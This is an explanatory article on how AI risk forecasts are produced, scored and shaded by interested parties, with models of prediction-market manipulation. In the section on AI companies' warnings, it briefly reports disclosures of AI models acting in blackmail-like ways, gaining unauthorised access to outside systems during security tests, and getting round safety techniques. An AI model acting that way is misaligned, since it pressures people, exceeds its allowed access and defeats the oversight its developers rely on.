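# Manipulation and strategic reporting in AI risk forecasting

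## How public AI forecasts are produced and what counts as a dishonest one

AI risk forecasting means giving probabilities or dates in answer to questions about the future of artificial intelligence, such as when a system will match human experts, which company will have the strongest model at the end of the year, and how likely a catastrophe is. Journalists, investors and officials use these forecasts, and many of the people who supply or can influence them stand to gain from a particular answer. A strategic report is a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes and is given for some gain. Manipulation includes false statements, but also trading to push a displayed probability up or down, and interfering with the event or with the source that decides the question. Most research on these problems deals with elections, economics and geopolitics, so its findings should be applied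 to AI with some care.

### Where the numbers come from

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets for real money, while Manifold uses play money. One Kalshi contract is on which company's model will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a set of tests whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models cannot do well from memory. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders in late August were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, which implies roughly a 60% chance. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%.

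A forecasting platform collects probability forecasts from many people and publishes an aggregate. Users earn points, a position on a leaderboard and sometimes a prize, but place no bets. Two of the best-known platforms are Metaculus, which calls its aggregate the "community prediction", and Good Judgment Open, whose top 2% of users are the pool from which Good Judgment draws its "superforecasters" (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*). In November 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* produced an estimate of 15 April 2030. To count, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a human. Manifold has a copy of the question with the same criteria, but bettors there arrived at an expected date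 in 2036. Part of the gap may arise because Manifold shows an average, which a few bets on very late dates can make much later, while Metaculus normally shows the median forecast.

Expert surveys and panels put questions to a chosen group. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median answer of 2050, which differs from the Metaculus date by twenty years. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND,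 finds that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

The audience for these numbers has grown quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that since November 2025 Polymarket and Kalshi have made deals with CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones, Yahoo Finance and Substack to put betting data into news coverage, and that nobody outside knows who pays whom, or how much. CNN's agreement covers its television, digital and social channels, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Platform forecasts have a narrower readership. Sempere and Lawsen say people have consulted them about nuclear war, the coronavirus and the rate of AI progress, among other subjects. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for the US executive branch, Congress and the national security community,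 and they concede that decision-makers have so far made little use of forecasts.

### Proper scoring rules

A platform cannot observe what a forecaster believes, so it chooses a score that it hopes will make honesty the best policy. Any score also needs a resolution, meaning a decision by a stated source or judge on how the question came out. Some prominent AI forecasts are not defined well enough to be resolved. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition of AGI, as Lee points out. The same report graded its ten predictions from the year before and counted two right, five partly right and three wrong, so Benaich does grade his predictions when their wording allows it.

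A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) defines the strict condition formally and notes that infinitely many rules satisfy it. The most familiar is the Brier score, which dates to a 1950 paper by Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

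Take a forecaster who believes that OpenAI has a 30% chance of leading the LiveBench coding ranking at the end of the year. If the forecaster reports a probability g, the score will be (1 − g)² should OpenAI lead and g² should it not. Weighted by the forecaster's own belief, the expected score is

0.3 × (1 − g)² + 0.7 × g².

| Report | Score if OpenAI leads | Score if it does not | Expected score |
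|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 30%. If the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports g, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (g − p)², where lower is better. The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when g equals p.

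The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the rule heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

The formula also shows that the Brier penalty for small lies is small. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 35% worsens their expected score by 0.0025, which even a modest gain from reporting the higher number could outweigh.

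### Reading a price as a probability

A market has no explicit score, but betting gives a similar incentive. Suppose a Yes contract costs c dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A trader who believes the event has probability p expects a profit of p − c from buying it. If the trader thinks the probability is 30% and the price is 20 cents, the expected profit is 10 cents per contract. If the price is 40 cents, the trader does better to buy No. A trader who cares only about expected profit and has enough money keeps buying until the price reaches p. With many traders, the price settles where the money behind Yes balances the money behind No. On some sites, a program sets prices by formula and takes the other side of each trade. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gives the usual interpretation of a price, which is that a share at 68 cents implies a 68% chance.

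That market, on Anthropic's valuation at its initial public offering, also shows how imprecise a probability read from prices can be. In early November 2026, Yes on a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at that price is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the 65.5% at the top of the page is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14 for a payout of $1. Gaps between buying and selling prices tend to be widest where few people trade, and only about $319,000 had been traded in the whole market, including about $12,000 on the highest bracket.

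A contract's price also depends on how long it takes to pay out. At an interest rate of 4% a year, a certain dollar ten years from now is worth about 68 cents today, so a contract on a sure but distant event should trade well below $1 unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Some traders buy contracts as insurance, so an investor in Anthropic might pay more than the fair price for one that pays out if the valuation disappoints. Traders who bet more money also have more influence on the price, so one rich and mistaken trader can outweigh a hundred careful ones until others bet against the mistake.

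A price refers to the event defined in the contract, which may not be the event in the headline. "Best AI model", for example, has had several meanings. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract follows the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of AI answers, and a tie for first place goes to the model with the higher score. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract is on whether a company will have the number one model on any day before a set date, and a tie does not count. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives a rule that uses the alphabetical order of company names as a last resort. In the LiveBench market, all nine contracts pay nothing if a company that Kalshi has not listed comes first. The panel in 商傳媒's report gave that a 9.5% chance. On that estimate, the nine contracts together are worth only about 90 cents, so a reader who scales their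 prices up to total 100% will overstate every listed company's chance.

### What honesty depends on

A proper score secures honest reports only under certain assumptions, and each form of misreporting violates at least one of them. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, liken a strictly proper score to a truth serum, but prove that it stops working when forecasters are impatient, which is quite ordinary.

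- The forecaster cares about the expected score and about nothing else. An outside interest breaks this: any gain from the published number or from the event, apart from the score or the bet. Shaded public statements come from outside interests, and so do trades meant to move a price. An employee who plans to trade on confidential knowledge has a reason to keep quiet, or to mislead people, until the trade is done, although the trade itself will tend to carry the price towards the truth. Plain dislike of risk also breaks the assumption. A report of 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and a cautious forecaster may give up a little expected score for that certainty. Hoga and Lehmann cite experiments by Armantier and Treich (2013) in which participants took opportunities to hedge or avoid risk when they stated probabilities.
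- The forecaster receives the score whatever happens, and waiting for it costs nothing. Nobody collects after a human extinction. In less drastic cases, a question of the form "Will this happen by 2040?" can pay out early only if the answer is yes, so an impatient forecaster gains by overstating the chance of an early event.
- The forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Someone who can postpone a model's release, or organise votes on a public leaderboard, can make a forecast come true. Publication may be enough by itself, if an early date for AGI draws in money that brings the date forward. Sarma and colleagues count this feedback among the limitations of current forecasting methods.
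- The forecaster does not compete for rank. Where only the top few places earn money, an extreme report can worsen the expected score and still improve the chance of a prize. A forecaster who dreads being the one with the worst answer has the opposite temptation, to move towards the visible crowd further than the evidence warrants. Economists call that herding.

All this assumes that the scoring rule is proper. Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that the rule Good Judgment Open then used was improper. Expert surveys usually don't score answers at all, so a respondent with an outside interest has only conscience and reputation as reasons to answer honestly.

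### Strategic reports, honest mistakes and learning from others

Most wrong forecasts are probably sincere. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so by a little. These results make it hard to detect dishonesty from motive alone, because company heads, who perhaps have the most obvious interest in fast progress, missed by less than superforecasters, who have no evident reason to play AI down.

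Forecasts can show a misleading pattern of errors even when nobody has misreported anything. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes in 2024, but it can't resolve as no until 2030, so anyone who checks the record in 2024 sees the early yeses and none of the later noes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events on a wide range of subjects. Only 35 of the events had resolved before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. This made the forecasters look more inclined to underestimate change than they were.

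Unconscious bias is harder to distinguish from strategic reporting, because it can also favor the forecaster's interests. The test is whether the forecaster believes the number. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a survey question differently, without changing the definition, can shift estimates of AI timelines by 10 to 15 years. A researcher whose answer shifts for that reason gains nothing from it and would probably defend either date in good faith. An employee of an AI company who has come to expect rapid progress because everyone at work does is probably sincere too. Such forecasts may be badly skewed, and readers have good reason to discount them, but they are not strategic reports.

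Copying other people can also be honest. Suppose a researcher privately expects general AI in 2040, sees the Metaculus date of 2030 and enters 2035. If the researcher took the forecasts of 1,900 other people as evidence and now believes 2035, the report is sincere and quite possibly better than the first guess. The report is strategic if the researcher still believes 2040 and entered 2035 to avoid looking eccentric, although Metaculus records the same number either way.

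Researchers can't observe what forecasters believe, so they study how incentives affect what forecasters report. In a laboratory, they can change the reward for a report and see whether the answers change. With real records, they can work out which way an incentive should bias forecasts and then look for that bias, as Hoga and Lehmann did with data from a forecasting tournament. There is no such test for the 25-point gap between Kalshi's traders and the panel over Anthropic's place on LiveBench. Somebody may have been pushing the price up, or one side may have known the models better.

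## What AI companies, investors and advocates gain from a forecast

For a forecaster who gains from the published number, one particular misreport pays best, and its size follows from the Brier rule. Suppose the forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports G, which the platform publishes. Misreporting adds (G − p)² to the expected score. Suppose also that the forecaster gains λ for each unit of G, where one unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100% and λ is an amount in Brier points. The forecaster then does best by minimising

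(G − p)² − λG.

The derivative, 2(G − p) − λ, is zero when

G = p + λ/2.

With λ = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 30% reports 40%. The ten extra percentage points lower the expected score by 0.01 but bring a gain of 0.02 from the higher number. The forecaster adds ten points to any belief up to 90% and reports 100% for any belief above that. Someone who gains from a low number has a negative λ and lowers the report by the same rule.

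Shading a forecast slightly produces a net gain because the loss grows with the square of the distortion, while the gain grows in proportion to it. The first point, from 30% to 31%, adds a loss of 0.0001 and a gain of 0.002, which is twenty times as large. The tenth point adds a loss of 0.0019, nearly as large as its gain, and an eleventh would add more loss than gain. Under this model, even a tiny outside interest leads to a small amount of shading.

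A platform can reduce the distortion by raising the reward for accuracy. Let S be the dollars a forecaster loses for each full Brier point, and V the dollars the forecaster would gain if the published number went from 0% to 100%. Then λ = V/S and the distortion is V/(2S), so to keep the distortion below d, S must be greater than V/(2d). Suppose an employee holds $10 million in company shares and thinks that moving a published forecast from 0% to 100% would raise the share price by 1%. Then V is $100,000.

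| Largest distortion allowed | Scoring stake needed | Stake for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 × V | $500,000 |
| 5 points | 10 × V | $1 million |
| 1 point | 50 × V | $5 million |

No forecasting platform pays one person anything like that for one question. Platforms' main protection is dilution. If a site published the plain average of 1,900 forecasts, each user could move it by only 1/1,900 of any change in their own report, and the temptation to misreport would shrink accordingly. A chief executive who names a date in an interview controls the whole number and faces no score, so only the fear of looking foolish later plays the role of S.

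Readers who know a forecaster's λ can subtract λ/2 from the report to recover what the forecaster believes. The forecaster then gains nothing from shading the report but has to keep doing it, because readers would subtract λ/2 from an honest report too. Readers can make this correction only if they know the size and direction of the forecaster's interest, and with AI, people often disagree even about the direction.

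### The sums involved

Anthropic's public offering shows how small a prediction market can be compared with the financial interests around it. Polymarket's contract on the company's valuation opened on 19 August 2026 and had about $319,000 in trading volume by early November. On 18 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Pricing the shares one cent higher would have raised another $9.8 million, about thirty times that trading volume. The offering also made many employees and early investors billionaires, most notably the seven founders (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

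There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the contract or that the funds buying the shares paid attention to it. The funds had a 335-page prospectus to consult. The comparison matters because a market relies on traders who profit by correcting a wrong price, and here the possible profit was trivial next to what others stood to gain from a high valuation.

### Who wants which number

The same person can want an early date for powerful AI and a low chance of catastrophe.

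| Group | Arrival of powerful AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Early, for fundraising, share sales and recruitment | Unclear: danger suggests power and may bring rules that burden smaller rivals, but it also invites restrictions |
| Investors who own AI shares | Early | Usually low |
| Investors betting against AI shares | Late | High, if alarm leads to restrictions |
| Safety advocates and their funders | Early, though a missed date costs credibility | High, up to the point where people stop listening |
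| Opponents of regulation | Late, to show there is no hurry, or early, to argue that a rival country will win | Low |
| Staff holding equity | Early | Unclear, as for their employers |

AI companies have the most to gain from forecasting early dates. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts drive funding and attract talent. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Its customers, however, can cut their spending fairly quickly. A company in that position needs shareholders and lenders to expect fast growth.

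Even so, a company may sometimes prefer its progress to look slow. Sarma and colleagues point out that most evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have an incentive to play up AI's contribution. They also expect the laboratories to be reluctant to share measurements of this automation, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive had more influence on a laboratory's figure.

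Investors' interests depend on when they plan to buy. Just before the offering, Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told *Newsweek* that the valuation was too high for his firm, and the billionaire Ken Fisher said that better chances to buy often come long after a company goes public. Both may have been sincere. But the shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), so buyers in the offering paid about $13.9 billion less than the market value of their shares a day later. Anyone hoping for shares in the offering therefore gained if other investors were doubtful on Wednesday, before trading began, and enthusiastic on Thursday. This makes an investor's purchases better evidence than an investor's remarks. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a far more robust signal than any specific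 date for AGI, although they warn that it can also reflect a bubble.

Employees who own shares have most of the company's interests in a forecast, and some could also bet on what they know. It is as hard to tell whether they gain from forecasts of danger as whether their employer does, and the loudest argument about motives has been about these forecasts.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, since buyers will assume that software able to end civilisation can also handle their email. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales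 Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who talk of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Seymour also argued that this talk distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

This argument requires that AI companies gain from looking powerful, which hardly anyone disputes, and that their warnings make the product more attractive to the people who pay for it. The second condition is plausible for talk of superintelligence. It is much less plausible for what Anthropic told investors, because a corporate customer would probably read most of it as a list of defects. According to Mills, the company disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, and that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Nolan (2026), in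 *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Warnings must then help the company more than they hurt it, and both sides have weak evidence on this. Seymour's side can point out that investors still bought Anthropic's shares, at a price above the expected range. But Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, so investors may have bought because of the revenue, despite the warnings. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that SpaceX, which also owns an AI business, went public in June at $1.77 trillion with 38 pages of risk factors in its prospectus, compared with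 93 in Anthropic's.

Warnings about AI can also hurt the company that issues them, because a government that thinks a model is dangerous may restrict it. The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gizmodo relayed a report that Anthropic would list public backlash against AI among its business risks. Some critics answer that regulation would help the largest companies by shutting out competitors, a view that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions. That might be true of licensing rules, but it is harder to see how a company would gain from an order to withdraw its own best model. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of warnings on a company's value. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers could at least look at how the price moves when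 its executives issue one.

The warnings are strategic reports only if the people who give them believe the danger is smaller than they say. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so that argument does not require them to be insincere. The available testimony suggests that the speakers are not exaggerating their fears. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and sound more afraid in private. Axios' reporters, who had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, found them increasingly worried. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the extinction forecast as absurd but credits Coxon with showing what people at the two companies are thinking.

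In September the investor Azeem Azhar wrote, in a post that SiliconANGLE quoted, that if Anthropic was honest about the risk, then the risk had better appear in its prospectus. The prospectus does say that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. US law requires companies to disclose material risks, and they can be sued for leaving one out but lose little by including one. After two senior employees had publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, a careful lawyer would have insisted on the sentence whatever the directors believed. The length of the risk section also proves little. It runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Mills' figures give 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

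So the warnings may help to sell AI, but the charge that they are insincere has little behind it.

### The charge against safety advocates

The same reasoning applies to the claim that safety advocates exaggerate danger for money and attention. Advocates and their funders do benefit when people are alarmed. A foundation that has spent years funding research on AI catastrophes looks wiser if catastrophe seems likely, and an organisation that depends on its grants has a similar reason to say that it is.

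Higher risk estimates may not always serve advocates. A campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at 95% may persuade people that nothing can be done, or that the campaigner is a crank. Early dates create urgency but are soon tested. Sarma and colleagues record that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, even though the new date conflicted with the scenario's title. A forecaster who cared only about raising alarm would have kept the earlier date for at least another year.

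As with the companies, the weakest part of the charge against advocates is the premise that they don't believe their own forecasts. Marcus and others argue that advocates are wrong, not that they are insincere. People who already think AI is very dangerous are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the field would produce high estimates even if everyone in it were candid. None of this rules out shading by a few points, which carries little penalty in the model and which no outsider could detect in a single estimate.

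### When a forecast runs against the forecaster's interest

Courts and historians give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, and the shading model explains why. If a forecaster reports 10% despite gaining from a low number, their true belief is at least 10%, whereas the same report from a forecaster who gains from a high number implies a true belief of at most 10%.

In a September reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He still worked for the company, which was weeks from publishing its prospectus. His estimate is a lower bound on what he believes if it hurt Anthropic, but an upper bound if it helped, as anyone who accepts the marketing argument will say. The two sides disagree about the sign of λ, so the number alone can't settle which bound it is.

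Other parts of the statement are more useful. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. That is hard to read as advertising for a company whose selling point is safety. But City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, and current models are what Anthropic sells. Nor did the estimate put Hubinger at odds with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Alignment researchers also gain some importance when others think alignment is urgent.

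Coxon gave up more. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In the model's terms, Coxon was still raising the alarm after most of λ was gone, which is decent evidence of sincerity. Coxon did still hold shares in OpenAI, a previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, but general panic about AI would presumably hurt both companies, so those shares don't explain much. The sacrifice doesn't show that Coxon's view of the risk was accurate. Coxon gave no probability to score, and people who resign over a danger are usually the ones who rate it highest.

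### What company leaders predicted and what happened

Forecasts of capability are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, at least when they have dates. In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In October, a month after the six-month deadline, he said that the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The forecast was far too early for software in general. In April 2025 the chief executive of Google, a technically advanced company, had said that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. In October 2026, seven months after the twelve-month deadline, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code", which implies that they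 did not yet write essentially all of it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did go on sale, but their effect on output was doubtful at first. In one trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had worked 20% faster. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to reach novel insights, and that came true. By October 2026, Ortutay was writing about systems that solve problems beyond human capacity.

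Two more forecasts cannot be scored yet. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, which puts the deadline between March and September 2027. This forecast will be hard to judge because "could be capable" may be true of a system that never tries. Sarma and colleagues report that early in 2026 leaders at several laboratories placed AGI one to four years away.

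The failed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, which could reflect either shading or honest enthusiasm. They are also a poor sample, since they are a handful of remarks that journalists remembered. Todd's broader comparison, in which company heads overestimated progress only slightly, is a better guide. If the heads were shading their forecasts, their private beliefs may have been more accurate. Readers who pushed every company forecast back by several years would have made poor predictions in this period.

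### Evidence from stock analysts

Unlike AI forecasting, finance has thousands of forecasts by people whose interests researchers can identify. Investment banks earn fees for taking companies public and also employ analysts who advise clients on which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, comparing analysts at the banks that had handled an offering with analysts elsewhere.

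In the month after the rules first allowed them to comment, analysts at the lead banks issued 50% more "buy" recommendations on the new companies than analysts at other firms. Share prices rose by an average of 2.7% when the recommendation came from the company's own bank and 4.4% when it came from an outsider, so investors gave less weight to the banks' recommendations. They still gave them too much weight, since the shares recommended by the companies' own banks later did worse than those recommended by outsiders.

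A bank's analysts could be too optimistic about its clients without being dishonest, because companies may hire whichever bank sincerely likes them most. Michaely and Womack also found that each bank's recommendations on other banks' clients generally did better than those on its own. This rules out the possibility that the banks merely had bad analysts. It counts less against sincere favouritism, since a bank could honestly overrate the companies that chose it.

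Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000 to see how their forecasts related to moves to more or less prestigious employers. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose earnings forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus also did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts covering companies that their own firm had taken public, and for the profession as a whole during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

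These findings apply best to forecasts about growth and capability from people who sell AI or its shares. These people clearly benefit from optimistic forecasts, and the finance results suggest that such an interest can bias forecasts even when companies report earnings every quarter and anyone can check the record. AI companies' leaders face weaker checks. The finding about booms is also a concern, given how much money has gone into AI.

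Findings on analyst bias carry over poorly to forecasts of catastrophe, where nobody has established whether a company gains from a higher or a lower forecast, and no outcome will reveal a bias. The size of the effect may also differ, because US regulators have restricted contact between analysts and investment bankers since 2003, and because an AI executive's knowledge of unreleased models may improve a forecast more than an analyst's knowledge of a client does. Anthropic now offers a closer test, because analysts at the banks that sold its shares and analysts at other firms will both forecast its earnings.

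## Trades meant to move a market's probability

A trader who wants a prediction market to show a higher chance of some event can buy Yes contracts until it does. This manipulates the price without changing the event itself, and the trader doesn't have to persuade anybody. But other traders can profit by pushing the price back. Economists have debated for more than twenty years whether they will, and several have tested this by moving prices themselves.

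### What it costs to move a price

On Manifold, a program sets prices by a formula called the constant-product rule. The program holds a pool of Yes shares and No shares, and each share pays one unit of money if it turns out right. When the pool holds y Yes shares and n No shares, the price of Yes is

n/(n + y).

A pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares stands at 50%. Suppose a trader spends 10.55 units on Yes. One Yes and one No share together pay one unit, so the program can turn the money into 10.55 new shares of each kind, which it adds to the pool. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of its two holdings is back at 100 × 100 = 10,000. The pool now holds 110.55 No shares, so the program keeps 90.45 Yes shares and the trader receives the other 20.10. The new price of Yes is 110.55/(110.55 + 90.45), or 55%.

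More generally, if the pool starts with s shares of each kind, raising the price from 50% to p costs

s × (√(p/(1 − p)) − 1).

The trader still holds most of this money's value in shares. If 50% was the right probability, the 20.10 shares are worth 10.05 units on average, so the trade has an expected cost of only 0.50 units.

| Price raised from 50% to | Money spent | Yes shares received | Expected loss if 50% was right |
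|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.6 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 40.8 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 73.2 | 115.5 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 200.0 | 266.7 | 66.7 |

Doubling a small push roughly quadruples the expected loss, so small distortions are cheap, as they are under the Brier score.

The manipulator's expected loss is another trader's expected gain. A trader who sees the price at 55% and believes the probability is 50% can buy No until the price returns to 50%, paying 9.55 units for 20.10 shares that are worth 10.05 on average. The expected profit is 0.50, which equals the manipulator's expected loss. On Polymarket, traders accept one another's offers instead of trading against a pool, so the cost of a push depends on how much others are offering to sell, but a manipulator still loses money to whoever takes the other side.

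### Why manipulators might make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that these losses act as a subsidy for informed traders. They adapt a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model one trader knows what a contract is worth, other people buy and sell at random, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total demand but not who is behind it. The informed trader's expected profit is

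½ × σᵥ × σᵤ,

where σᵥ measures how uncertain the dealer is about the contract's value and σᵤ measures how much the random trading varies (both are standard deviations). Twice as much random trading means twice the profit, because the informed trader can hide larger orders in it. The price stays as accurate as before, since the informed orders grow in proportion to the noise.

Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who wants the price to be near a private target and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it. If they expect a company to buy about 1,000 contracts on its own AI model, they learn nothing from a purchase of 1,000, and the price doesn't change. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulation has any effect, and it works like random trading. It makes good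 information more profitable, so traders put more effort into finding it, and the price can become more accurate on average.

Hanson's claim that manipulators make market prices more accurate is about averages. In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, he accepts that a particular trade can still distort the price if other traders think the buyer may know something and underestimate how badly the buyer wants a high price. He also says that the theory is no absolute guarantee. An official who consults hundreds of market prices might benefit from the general improvement, but a journalist who quotes a single price may be quoting one that a manipulator has distorted.

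People disagree about whether AI companies gain from forecasts of catastrophe, which makes the companies' public statements hard to correct for bias. In Hanson and Oprea's model, this uncertainty does not make a prediction market less accurate on average, because uncertainty about the manipulator's target is what creates the subsidy for informed trading.

### What the other traders need

The argument requires other traders who know that manipulation is possible, have money to bet against it, have their own information, and can expect to collect their winnings reasonably soon.

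Someone who has never considered manipulation will take a sudden rise in the price of a contract on Google's next model as a sign that a well-informed person is buying. That is often right, but if the rise comes from manipulation, a trader who believes it may buy too and make the distortion larger. Suspicion protects against this, but it can also lead people to ignore useful information. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports experiments in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. When the market contained manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion alone led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. A company that disliked a market's forecast might therefore weaken its influence just by hinting that the market was rigged.

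The need for money is a more serious difficulty. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an early version of the theory by Hanson and Oprea, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, caring only about expected profit. A blog post from the same year, *Manipulating futures markets*, called the argument unconvincing because of this assumption. The usual defence is that bets in small markets are tiny compared with traders' wealth, so risk should hardly matter. But correcting the push from 50% to 55% means staking 9.55 units, with an even chance of losing them all, for an expected profit of half a unit. A trader who believes the probability is 50% and follows a standard rule for cautious betting, maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake at most 9% of their wealth when No costs 45 cents. They would stake less as the price recovers, so one such trader won't bring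 it all the way back.

Limits on deposits can keep prices wrong for a very long time, according to *Prediction market manipulation* (2010), which discusses a temperature market on the New Zealand site iPredict. The author doubted that a manipulator was responsible for that market's price, because no policy depended on it, and thought a wealthy trader was a more likely cause. A cap on bets restrains both manipulators and the people who would correct them, so its net effect depends on which group has more money. The American site PredictIt capped each person's stake at $3,500 per market as of 2025, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

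Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, used computer simulations to study what a very rich trader can do. They put 100 well-informed simulated traders in a market with one "whale", who held much of the money and always valued the contract about 10 points too high. They also derived a formula for the error once the price settles:

error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

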